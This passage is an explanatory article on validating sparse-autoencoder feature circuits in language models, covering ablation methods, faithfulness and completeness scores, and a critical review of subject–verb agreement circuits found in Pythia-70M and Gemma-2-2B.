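# Validating sparse autoencoder circuits found in pretrained language models

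## Features, circuits and the two ablation scores

A feature circuit is a proposed explanation of one behaviour of a language model. It is a small graph whose nodes are patterns in the model's internal activity and whose links represent one pattern's influence on another. Researchers usually get these patterns, called features, from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents the model's activity using a few features from a large learned set. The standard example is subject–verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is".

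Research on such circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. Much of the difficulty with feature circuits is in the testing, because a circuit combines several hypotheses and most tests address only one of them.

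### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities.

The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "cabinet" can pick up something the model computed at "keys". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to *d* numbers. Attention and MLP both add their outputs to the vector that came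 in. The running sum is the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define layer by layer:

residual stream after layer *i* = residual stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

This sum keeps its earlier terms, so an early layer can directly influence a much later one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a communication channel that all components share. The model computes its logits from the stream's value after the last layer.

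Researchers call each of these intermediate vectors an activation and each of its coordinates a neuron. Some neurons are coordinates of the expanded vector inside the MLP, and others are coordinates of the MLP's output, after the projection back to *d* numbers.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Taking a network apart neuron by neuron works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a counting argument for why this should happen. If a layer has *n* neurons and responds to far more than *n* distinct properties of text, the average neuron must respond to more than one.

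The same paper gives an example in which many individual neurons inside early MLPs separate a compound such as "social security" almost perfectly from other word pairs that share one of its words. Such a neuron is also active on plenty of unrelated text, in some cases more strongly, so it is not a detector for the phrase even though it looks like one in that comparison. Several neurons together single out the phrase because they all respond to "social security" but their other triggers do not overlap, so their sum is large only for the phrase.

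*Superposition* means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced polysemantic neurons in small artificial networks. Its authors only suspect that superposition also occurs in real models, because predictions from the toy networks fit what people had observed.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Take an activation *x* from one place in the model. The SAE rewrites it as

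*x* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ + *b* + *ε*(*x*)

Each *v*ᵢ is a feature, a direction of length one that is the same for every input. The number *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the feature's activation on the input *x*; it is never negative, and on most tokens it is zero. The vector *b* is constant. The sum plus *b* is the reconstruction, and *ε*(*x*) is the error, which is *x* minus the reconstruction. The equation therefore holds exactly for any SAE, even a bad one, whose error is large.

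In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the study that produced the agreement circuits, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of this kind for Pythia-70M, a research model with about 70 million parameters. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. To compute the feature activations, the SAE subtracts a bias from *x*, multiplies by a learned matrix, adds a second bias and replaces every negative result with zero.

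Nobody tells the SAE which features to find. Training adjusts its matrices and biases to make one quantity small:

reconstruction error + *λ* × (sum of the feature activations)

The constant *λ* controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. If it is close to zero, the SAE can use many features on each token and rebuild *x* very closely, but hundreds of active features are hardly easier for a reader to interpret than neurons. A larger *λ* reduces the number of active features but leaves more of *x* in the error. The residual-stream SAEs of Marks and colleagues had 54 to 108 active features per token on average, depending on the layer, and accounted for 85 to 96 per cent of the variance in the activations. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google model of about two billion parameters, they used SAEs that others had published. Several versions were available for each place in the model, differing mainly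 in sparsity, and they chose the ones whose average was closest to 100 active features per token.

The training objective rewards few active features and a close fit to the model's activations, but it doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful. The resulting features often make sense to people, but this is an empirical finding and need not hold for any given feature.

Marks and colleagues include the reconstruction error in the circuit. At each place in the model, they treat the whole vector *ε*(*x*) as a single node, the error node, alongside the features. This makes the decomposition exact, so the graph describes the original model rather than a slightly different one that runs on reconstructions. However, the circuit may then depend partly on nodes that no one can interpret.

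### Circuits and contrastive pairs

The two sides of the SAE equation are equal, so replacing *x* with the right-hand side throughout the model doesn't change any output. Researchers can then measure and alter each feature activation and each error separately. A feature circuit is a small set of these activations and errors, with weighted links between them.

When sentences all follow one template, the word in a given slot always plays the same role, so Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two positions as two nodes. For example, a "plural noun" feature at the subject is a separate node from the same feature at a noun in a later phrase. The weight of a link between two nodes is an estimate of how much the earlier node changes the output by acting directly on the later one, while all nodes in between keep their original values.

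Research on circuits predates SAEs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model. The circuit's nodes are 26 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The model uses it to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The paper also introduced the criteria of faithfulness and completeness, along with a third, minimality, which requires that a circuit contain no irrelevant nodes.

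Researchers must define a behaviour before they can search for its cause. They usually do this with a contrastive pair, two inputs that differ in one respect and call for different outputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The comparison cancels out whatever the two inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" isolates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation isolates the parts that register the language. Similarly, singular–plural pairs can reveal nodes that carry grammatical number, but not nodes that register that a verb is due next, if those nodes have the same value for both inputs.

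One also needs a number to measure the output. For agreement, it is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, such as "are" minus "is" after "The teachers". Some papers use log-probabilities, which give the same result because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels in the subtraction. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this difference more than other measures because a component that raises both logits equally leaves it unchanged, and because contributions to the residual stream add up in it almost linearly. They also warn that it can rise because the wrong verb became less likely, even if the right one became no more likely.

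### Three ways to ablate a node

Ablating a node means overwriting its value while the model runs, so that the original value has no effect downstream. The result depends on the replacement value.

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a component's average activation as a constant offset, and they found the results noisy. The objection is weaker for SAE features, which are already zero on most tokens. But a feature that is active in every agreement sentence may still supply something constant that later layers depend on, and zero ablation removes that too.

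Mean ablation replaces a node's activation with its average over a dataset. This removes whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of dataset determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on sentences in which one name always occurs twice, but they averaged over similar sentences with three different names. Averaging over the test sentences would have preserved the information that a name is duplicated, which is largely what the circuit computes. For subject-verb agreement, averaging over singular and plural subjects removes the subject's number and preserves the template's grammar.

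The remaining option is to swap in the value that the node takes on another input, typically the other member of the contrastive pair. Papers call this activation patching or resample ablation. Its main advantage, according to *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that the node only takes values that it would really have. An average may not be such a value. For example, a feature with activation 0 on every singular subject and 8 on every plural one has a mean of 4, which it never takes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also distinguishes mean ablation, which measures the effect of inserting one average value, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of inserting many values. The two results can differ in a nonlinear model.

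Marks and colleagues replace values in three ways. They swap values between paired inputs to find the agreement circuits, then use mean ablation to test them. For tasks without paired inputs, they set the values to zero.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Both scores compare runs of the model with different nodes ablated. Let m(C) be the average output measure over a dataset when the nodes of circuit C run normally and every other node sits at its mean. M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node ablated. Then

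faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same ratio for the model without the circuit, M∖C, in which the nodes of C sit at their means and everything else runs normally:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Subtracting m(∅) gives the fully ablated model a score of zero, so the circuit gets no credit for what that model already gets right. The fully ablated model still contains what the inputs have in common, and it may favor the right verb for reasons unrelated to the particular sentence. For example, the test set may have more plural subjects than singular ones, and the model may slightly prefer plural verbs.

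The table gives example numbers for an invented circuit. Its last column converts each logit difference into the odds of the right verb over the wrong one.

| What runs normally | Average logit difference | Odds at that difference |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 4.0 | about 55 to 1 |
| The circuit alone | 2.2 | about 9 to 1 |
| Everything except the circuit | 0.58 | about 1.8 to 1 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | about 1.5 to 1 |

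The gap between the full model and the fully ablated one is 4.0 − 0.4 = 3.6. Faithfulness is (2.2 − 0.4) / 3.6 = 0.5, and completeness is (0.58 − 0.4) / 3.6 = 0.05.

A faithfulness of 0.5 means that the circuit, with the rest of the model fixed at average values, recovers half of the model's input-dependent preference for the right verb. This is different from getting half of the sentences right. An accuracy test might show hardly any loss, because at a difference of 2.2 the right verb is still nine times as likely as the wrong one. For completeness, despite the name, a low score is better. A completeness of 0.05 means that, with the circuit disabled, the rest of the model recovers only a twentieth of the same preference.

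The two scores do not have to add up to 1, and here they add up to 0.55. The circuit alone supplies 50 per cent of the gap and the rest of the model alone supplies 5 per cent. The other 45 per cent appears only when both are running, so the circuit depends on nodes outside it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show how tests of this sort can diverge, and the same gates show why one score is not enough. Suppose that nodes A and B can each supply the subject's number without the other (an OR gate), and that the proposed circuit contains only A. Its faithfulness is 1, the ideal score, but its completeness is also 1, the worst score, because B still supplies the number when A is removed. Now suppose that the output needs both nodes (an AND gate). Removing A destroys the behaviour, so completeness is an ideal 0, but faithfulness is also 0 because A alone cannot produce the behaviour.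 Redundancy of the OR kind exists in real models: Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name only after an ablation has disabled the heads that normally do it.

A circuit's faithfulness and completeness scores mean little unless we also know how many nodes it contains, because the whole model trivially has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Heimersheim and Nanda would rather see a circuit that recovers 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components than one that recovers 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

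Faithfulness can exceed 1. Some components make the right answer less likely, as two of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit do, and a circuit that omits them can outscore the full model. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help performance and for finding every component with a measurable effect, helpful or harmful. If the goal is the first, a score of 1.2 is better than 1, but if it is the second, 1.2 is an error of 0.2 because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

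### What "validated" can mean

Calling a feature circuit validated can mean that its features are labeled correctly, that its nodes cause the output, or that its links describe how the computation runs. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A researcher labels a feature, for example as "plural noun", after looking at the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. The label may be wrong, since a feature that is active on words ending in "s" would produce much the same list of examples. A wrong label does not change faithfulness or completeness because neither formula contains a label, so shuffling all the labels in a circuit would leave both scores the same.

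The evidence about labels comes from human ratings. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest estimated effects on agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…") averaged 62.3, and the corresponding neurons, which were coordinates of the model's activations outside any SAE, averaged 30.2. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The ratings measure whether people could see a pattern, but an easily seen pattern can still be a poor description of when the feature is active. Marks and colleagues also note that labels may vary between annotators.

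Mueller and colleagues, however, compared methods for isolating the part of an activation that carries a specified variable in a task, and found that SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation. So features can be easier to interpret than neurons without matching the concepts a researcher has in mind any more closely.

The two scores address the claim that the nodes cause the output. Because they rest on interventions, they are much stronger evidence than the observation that a feature tends to be active when the model picks a plural verb. Still, the conclusion holds for one dataset, one output measure and one kind of ablation, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor changes in the ablation can change the scores a great deal. An intervention also puts the model in a state it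 would not otherwise be in. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on a vision model, cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which altering part of an activation changed the behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than through the one that normally carries the information. Even a correct causal finding can be uninformative. Li and Subramani object that scores of this sort show neither that the same nodes recur across inputs nor that they belong to this task more than to others.

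The scores of Marks and colleagues do not test the links in a feature circuit, although the links are the part that looks most like an explanation. Their formula sets everything outside the circuit to its mean and keeps all the connections between the nodes inside, whether or not the diagram shows them, so deleting every link from the diagram would not change the faithfulness score. The weights on the links come from a separate estimate.

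Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that node ablation cannot tell apart. In subject-verb agreement, for example, a "plural subject" feature might affect the output only by switching on a "plural verb" feature. Or it might push the model towards "are" directly, while the "plural verb" feature responds to it and strengthens or weakens that push. Ablating either node lowers the score in both cases. Telling the two apart requires path patching, which intervenes on a single path by giving the later node an altered version of the earlier one while the rest of the model receives the original. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find their circuit in GPT-2 small, but, as Miller and colleagues point out, they ablated nodes to measure its faithfulness.

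## How the subject–verb agreement circuit was found

To find their agreement circuits, Marks and colleagues first estimated how strongly each feature affects the model's choice of verb, and kept the features with large estimates. They then looked at what those features respond to and labelled them. The selection of features therefore depends on a numerical approximation, and the labels depend on human judgement.

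### The sentences and the features

The sentences come from a 2021 study of agreement by Finlayson and colleagues. Marks and colleagues adapted them into pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The pairs cover four sentence structures.

| Structure | Example input | Right verb | Right verb if the subject changes number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
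| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The two relative-clause examples differ only in the word "like", which changes the noun that the next verb agrees with. After "The athlete that the managers", the verb agrees with "managers". After "The athlete that the managers like", it agrees with "athlete". In each case, the other noun is a distraction.

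In the last example both nouns are plural, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would also choose the right verb form. The paired input, "The secretary near the cars", controls for this because a node that responds only to "cars" has the same value on both inputs and so has an effect of zero.

During the search, the output measure is the log-probability of the verb that fits the other input minus the log-probability of the verb that fits the current one. For "The parents", that is log P("is") − log P("are"). This reverses the sign of "right minus wrong", which doesn't affect faithfulness because its numerator and denominator both change sign. The reversed sign makes effects easy to read, since nodes that support the right verb have positive effects and nodes that favour the wrong verb have negative ones. For example, if replacing a node's value with its value from "The parent"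 raises the measure, the node had been supporting "are".

For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs: one for the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), and three for each of the six layers, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They trained each SAE on about two billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Some SAE features tend to become permanently inactive during training, so every 25,000 steps they reset any feature that had not been active in the previous 12,500.

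For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs published by Lieberum and colleagues in 2024. These SAEs have 16,384 features each and use a different activation function, which keeps a feature at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. They are also applied at slightly different places in the model. The attention SAEs take the vector before attention's final projection, and the MLP SAEs take the MLP's output after a normalisation step. Marks and colleagues left out the embedding SAEs, which were still experimental. With three SAEs in each of 26 layers, Gemma has about 1.28 million features at every token position.

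### Estimating the effect of every node

With the features and errors substituted into the model, Marks and colleagues run it on both inputs of a pair and store the value of every node. Call the input under study "clean" and the other member of the pair "patch". The indirect effect of a node *a* on the output measure *m* is

IE = *m*(clean input, with *a* set to *a*_patch) − *m*(clean input)

This is the quantity they want, but computing it exactly takes a separate run of the model for each node and each pair of inputs. Most features are zero on both inputs and need no run, but hundreds of candidates can remain at each position. Gradients give an estimate with less computation. The gradient of *m* with respect to *a* is the rate at which *m* changes when *a* changes slightly, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all nodes.

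Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the distance the node has to move:

IE ≈ (gradient of *m* at *a*_clean) × (*a*_patch − *a*_clean)

An error node is a whole vector, so the product is a dot product. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many nodes there are. It is exact if *m* is a linear function of *a*, and can be badly wrong if *m* is flat at the clean value and steep elsewhere.

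Integrated gradients is the remedy that Marks and colleagues chose. It takes the gradient at several values between the two ends and averages:

IE ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ_α [gradient of *m* at *α* *a*_clean + (1 − *α*) *a*_patch] × (*a*_patch − *a*_clean)

They use *N* = 10 steps, with *α* = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. The node is at its patch value when *α* = 0 and nine tenths of the way to its clean value when *α* = 0.9.

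For example, suppose the output measure depends on a node's activation *a* as max(0, *a* − 1), so the gradient is 0 when *a* is below 1 and 1 when *a* is above 1. If the activation is 0 on the clean input and 3 on the patch input, the true effect is max(0, 2) − max(0, −1) = 2. Attribution patching uses the gradient at the clean value, which is 0, so its estimate is 0 × 3 = 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at ten evenly spaced values from 0.3 to 3. Seven of these are above 1, so its estimate is 7/10 × 3 = 2.1.

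Moving the same node the other way, from 3 to 0, gives a different kind of error:

| Movement | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 3 to 0 | −2 | −3 | −1.8 |

Here the curve is steep at the starting point, and attribution patching treats it as equally steep all the way down. The method can therefore overestimate or underestimate a node's effect. Underestimates are worse for a search, because a node with an estimate near zero is left out of the circuit and nobody checks it again.

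Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 inputs from the relative-clause data. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects in the MLP of layer 0 and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients was much closer there, so they used it for the circuits. Attribution patching may be less accurate for early nodes because they act through more nonlinear steps before reaching the output. The published comparison stops at layer 6, so it doesn't cover most of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

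Integrated gradients gives the better estimate but takes more computation. Only nodes that do not depend on each other can share a pass, because changing an earlier node also changes the nodes downstream of it. The extra computation therefore grows with the number of integration steps and the depth of the model. Later work replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs only one backward pass.

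Both estimates also require care with the error nodes. If a feature's activation rises slightly, the reconstruction changes and the error changes by the opposite amount, so their sum stays the same. An ordinary gradient calculation would include both changes and return zero for every feature. To avoid this, Marks and colleagues hold the error constant when computing the features' gradients. Holding it constant would distort the gradients of earlier nodes, so for those they pass the gradient through as if the SAE were not there.

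A search that tests one node at a time can miss both nodes in the OR gate from the previous section. Swapping either node alone leaves the output unchanged, so its indirect effect is exactly zero, and a more accurate estimate of that effect would not help find it.

### From estimates to a graph

Marks and colleagues average each node's estimated effect over all the pairs and keep the node if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold. Nodes that consistently push towards the wrong verb therefore stay in the circuit. A node that helps in half of the sentences and hurts equally in the other half has an average effect of zero, so it is left out.

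Averaging position by position works because the sentences follow a template. For ordinary text, where the fifth word can be anything, the method sums a feature's effects over all positions in a passage and then averages over passages, so each feature appears in the circuit only once.

The links come next. Marks and colleagues estimate the weight of a link from an earlier node *u* to a later node *d* as a product of three numbers:

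link weight ≈ (change in *m* per unit of *d*) × (direct change in *d* per unit of *u*) × (*u*_patch − *u*_clean)

"Direct" means that the calculation treats all nodes between *u* and *d* as constants. Suppose a "plural noun" feature falls from 5 to 0 when the subject becomes singular. Each unit of it directly adds 0.4 to a "plural verb" feature, and each unit of the "plural verb" feature lowers the measure by 0.3. The link weight is then (−0.3) × 0.4 × (−5) = 0.6. They average the weights over the pairs in the same way and discard links below a second threshold.

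Both rates in this formula are gradients at the clean input, so the links get the one-step estimate even though the nodes get the ten-step one. The one-step estimate can miss links because SAE features are usually zero. On a singular sentence, the "plural verb" feature may be inactive, and a small increase in the "plural noun" feature leaves it inactive. The estimated link is then zero, even if the full change from singular to plural would activate the "plural verb" feature. The accuracy check on 30 inputs covered nodes but not links, so there is less reason to trust the links in the diagram than the nodes.

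Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that gave circuits small enough to label by hand with a faithfulness above 0.2. For agreement across a relative clause, a node in Pythia-70M needs an average effect above 0.1, which means that swapping its value multiplies the odds between the two verbs by about 1.1 or more. The node threshold for Gemma-2-2B is 0.073, and the link threshold in both models is about a tenth of the node threshold. The resulting circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each has a faithfulness of 0.21, so the mechanism they describe comes from circuits that recover about a fifth of the models' performance.

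### The proposed routes from subject to verb

In their 2025 conference talk, Marks and colleagues showed the Pythia circuit with its individual labels, using the input "The girls that the assistants hate". All 86 nodes are at three of the words.

| Word | Features | Error nodes | Some of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| girls | 48 | 8 | "women"; "animate plural nouns"; "plural subjects" |
| that | 5 | 4 | "relative pronouns"; "tokens after plural nouns" |
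| hate | 16 | 5 | "promotes singular verb forms"; "end of plural NPs, promotes plural verbs" |

("NP" stands for noun phrase, a noun and everything that modifies it.) At "girls", the features in the embeddings and first layers are mostly specific to one word or a small group of words, while later features cover plural nouns in general. No node sits at "the" or "assistants", so in the circuit the subject's number passes from "girls" and "that" to "hate" without going through the noun in between.

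Marks and colleagues interpret the circuit as two routes that start from the same features at the subject. On the direct route, features that respond to the subject's number raise the probability of all matching verb forms. The boundary route also uses features that respond to the start or end of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. These features help attention carry the subject's number to the last word of the clause or phrase, where the model predicts the verb.

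The two routes are less separate than this description suggests. The model makes its prediction from the last position, and only attention can move information between positions, so the direct route needs attention too. The routes differ in whether the boundary features take part. That claim depends on the estimated links, and Marks and colleagues did not test it by blocking one route and leaving the other open.

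The labels of the boundary features must also be incomplete. Both members of a pair contain "that" in the same position, so a feature that responded only to relative pronouns would have the same activation on "The girl that" and "The girls that", and its effect would be zero. If a feature labeled "relative pronouns" passes the threshold, its activation must also depend on the subject's number, which the label omits. The label "tokens after plural nouns", used at the same position, is better because it mentions number.

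Gemma's circuit follows the same general plan but adds features that Marks and colleagues call noun-phrase number trackers. A tracker becomes active at a noun of a particular grammatical number and stays active until the noun phrase ends. Their example is a feature in the residual stream of layer 12 that is active throughout phrases with a plural head noun, except on a singular phrase inside them. In "The girls that the teacher sees", it would be active at "girls" and "that", inactive at "the teacher", and active again at "sees". Trackers raise the probability of matching verbs wherever they are active, most strongly at the end of the phrase. Gemma can therefore keep the subject's number available between the subject and the end of the phrase, whereas in Pythia's small circuit it appears only at the subject, the relative pronoun and the last word.

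Marks and colleagues report that in each model, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85 per cent of its features with the relative-clause circuit, and that many of the same features respond to prepositions and to relative pronouns. They conclude that the models handle the two structures in mostly the same way. The overlap is evidence of some generality, since the search ran separately on each kind of sentence and nothing forced it to return the same features.

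The 85 per cent figure is harder to interpret, at least for Gemma. The published prepositional-phrase circuit uses a node threshold of 0.5, about seven times the 0.073 used for the relative clause, and Marks and colleagues do not say which circuit's features the 85 per cent is a share of. Most of a short list of features from a strict threshold may well appear in a long list from a lenient one, even when the models process the two structures rather differently.

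Simple agreement and agreement within a relative clause overlap less with the other two, which fits what Finlayson and colleagues had found. In both cases the verb comes right after its subject, so the circuits are simpler. Features for the subject's number feed features that favour a verb form. Many of these features also appear in the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, but the simpler circuits lack its features for boundaries, which these sentences do not require.

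### Evidence for the labels

In the talk, Marks and colleagues remark that the relative-clause circuit matches human intuition. That makes the account easy to accept, but people who expect to find a number detector are also more likely to see one in a list of examples, even if it isn't there. The researchers labeled the circuit's features themselves. They could not interpret the error nodes, which make up 17 of the 86 nodes in Pythia's relative-clause circuit, so they grouped them by position and by the other nodes nearby.

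The ratings in the previous section are the only check by outsiders. For each feature or neuron, a rater saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, and passages with its activation marked in shades of blue. The rater then described it and scored how interpretable it was and how complex its meaning was.

The agreement features scored about ten points higher for interpretability than random features, but they were by no means transparent. Features from another of the study's tasks, classifying professions, averaged 81.5, almost twenty points more than the agreement features. Neurons that matter more to the agreement task don't seem to be easier to interpret, since the most influential ones scored slightly lower than random neurons, which averaged 32.6.

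Marks and colleagues recruited the raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they acknowledge that this influenced the results. They also noticed that raters tended to describe a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook syntactic patterns such as "plural nouns", which is a particular problem for a study of grammar.

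The raters wrote their own descriptions instead of judging the labels in the circuit, so a high score does not confirm the label in the diagram. All the ratings are for Pythia. For Gemma, Marks and colleagues cite Lieberum and colleagues, who found the Gemma Scope features about as interpretable as those of other leading SAE designs. That finding gives little information about the particular features in Gemma's agreement circuit, including the number trackers.

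### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Human ratings of features are slow, so researchers often automate them. One language model reads examples of a feature's activity and writes a label, and a model then uses the label to predict where the feature is active. If the predictions are good, the feature gets a high automated interpretability score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined these scores for a transformer with random weights, which cannot have learned anything worth explaining.

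Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they also fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

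Heap and colleagues scored 100 features per SAE. In the main test, a language model was given a feature's label and passages with certain tokens marked, and predicted whether those were the tokens on which the feature was active. For Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smaller models, the random copies did relatively worse. This somewhat reduces the doubt about the agreement circuit in Pythia-70M, although Heap and colleagues describe even the 70M curves as similar.

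Random models can score well because many of their features respond to a single word. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, and an SAE can pick those vectors out. In random copies of Pythia-6.9B, for example, there are features for "papers", "small" and "tasks". Such a feature is easy to label, and the label makes accurate predictions, but the feature reflects the input rather than any learned computation. These features cannot form in the control, where a word has no stable vector.

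The average score does not reflect this difference, but another measure does. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy of that distribution. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones, where the features with a wide spread were harder to explain. Only the trained model had a notable group of features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score cannot show that SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more. They also note earlier work on single-layer transformers in which the scores did distinguish trained models from random ones.

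The result weakens some labels in the agreement circuits more than others. Marks and colleagues selected features for their effect on the verb, and a random transformer has no reliable preference for the right verb, so it has no agreement behaviour for a circuit to explain. But the features for "women", "mothers" or "doctors" at the start of Pythia's circuit resemble features that SAEs also find in random networks. Their labels are probably right but explain little. The explanation therefore depends on the abstract features, such as those for the end of a plural noun phrase, and an average rating over 30 features does not show whether people could interpret these as easily as the single-word features.

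In a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, mainly in layer 12, the layer the number tracker example comes from. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random. In another, they randomly fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active, so the SAE learned only thresholds and directions. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts through the features.

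The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a perpendicular component of 0.6 that can point in any direction, which leaves the SAE considerable room to learn. Even with fixed directions, the SAE learns when each feature should be active, which is what the automated score measures. The near-tie therefore shows that an SAE can score well with directions that training barely determined, so a good score does not prove that the SAE has found the model's own variables. It does not show that ordinary SAE features are arbitrary.

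Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs they tried accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Grammatical number is common in English text, so SAEs may be more likely to recover the simplest agreement features than these rates suggest, but that reasoning does not extend to rarer ones, such as a feature for the end of a relative clause with a plural subject.

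The nodes of a circuit may also depend on the SAE's random initialization. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs that differed only in their initialization learned different features. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, had only 30 per cent of their features in common. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations, the type Marks and colleagues used for Pythia, were more stable. Marks and colleagues used one set of SAEs per model, so their study does not show whether a second set would yield the same groups of features, with the same two routes between them.

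## What ablation shows about the agreement circuit

Even if the labels are doubtful, the selected nodes may still cause the model's choice of verb. Marks and colleagues tested this by ablation, on pairs of sentences they had not used in the search. They replaced each ablated node's value with its mean at the same position, and computed faithfulness and completeness at many node thresholds to score circuits of many sizes.

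### Scores on unseen sentences

For comparison, Marks and colleagues ran the same search on neurons, here meaning coordinates of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit nodes that recover most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that recover half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Circuit nodes to ablate to remove the behaviour | a few | a few |
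| Neurons to ablate for the same effect | hundreds | thousands |

The first row is good evidence that a small set of nodes carries much of the information about the subject's number. In Gemma, 500 nodes out of more than a million candidates are enough for more than half of the effect. The test sentences use different vocabulary from the search sentences, so the result also extends to new words. But both sets follow the same four templates, so the scores may not hold for agreement in ordinary text.

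The comparison with neurons is less clear. An error node counts as one node, but it is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron, so Marks and colleagues also scored circuits without error nodes. The choice of neurons also matters, and Arora and colleagues argue that neurons inside the MLP are a stronger baseline.

In the completeness test, the behaviour disappears even though all the error nodes run normally. The errors may well still contain number information, but it is not enough to produce the right verb. The result is also evidence against a backup route like the one in GPT-2 small, because a second, independent route from subject to verb would preserve Pythia's preference for the right verb after the first was removed.

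However, removing a few nodes is often enough to break a behaviour. Features at the last position that directly make "are" or "is" more likely would be obvious candidates, since disabling them blocks the influence of whatever comes before, whichever route it takes. A completeness near 0 therefore shows that the model needs these nodes, but not that the earlier part of the diagram is right.

### The circuits with labels

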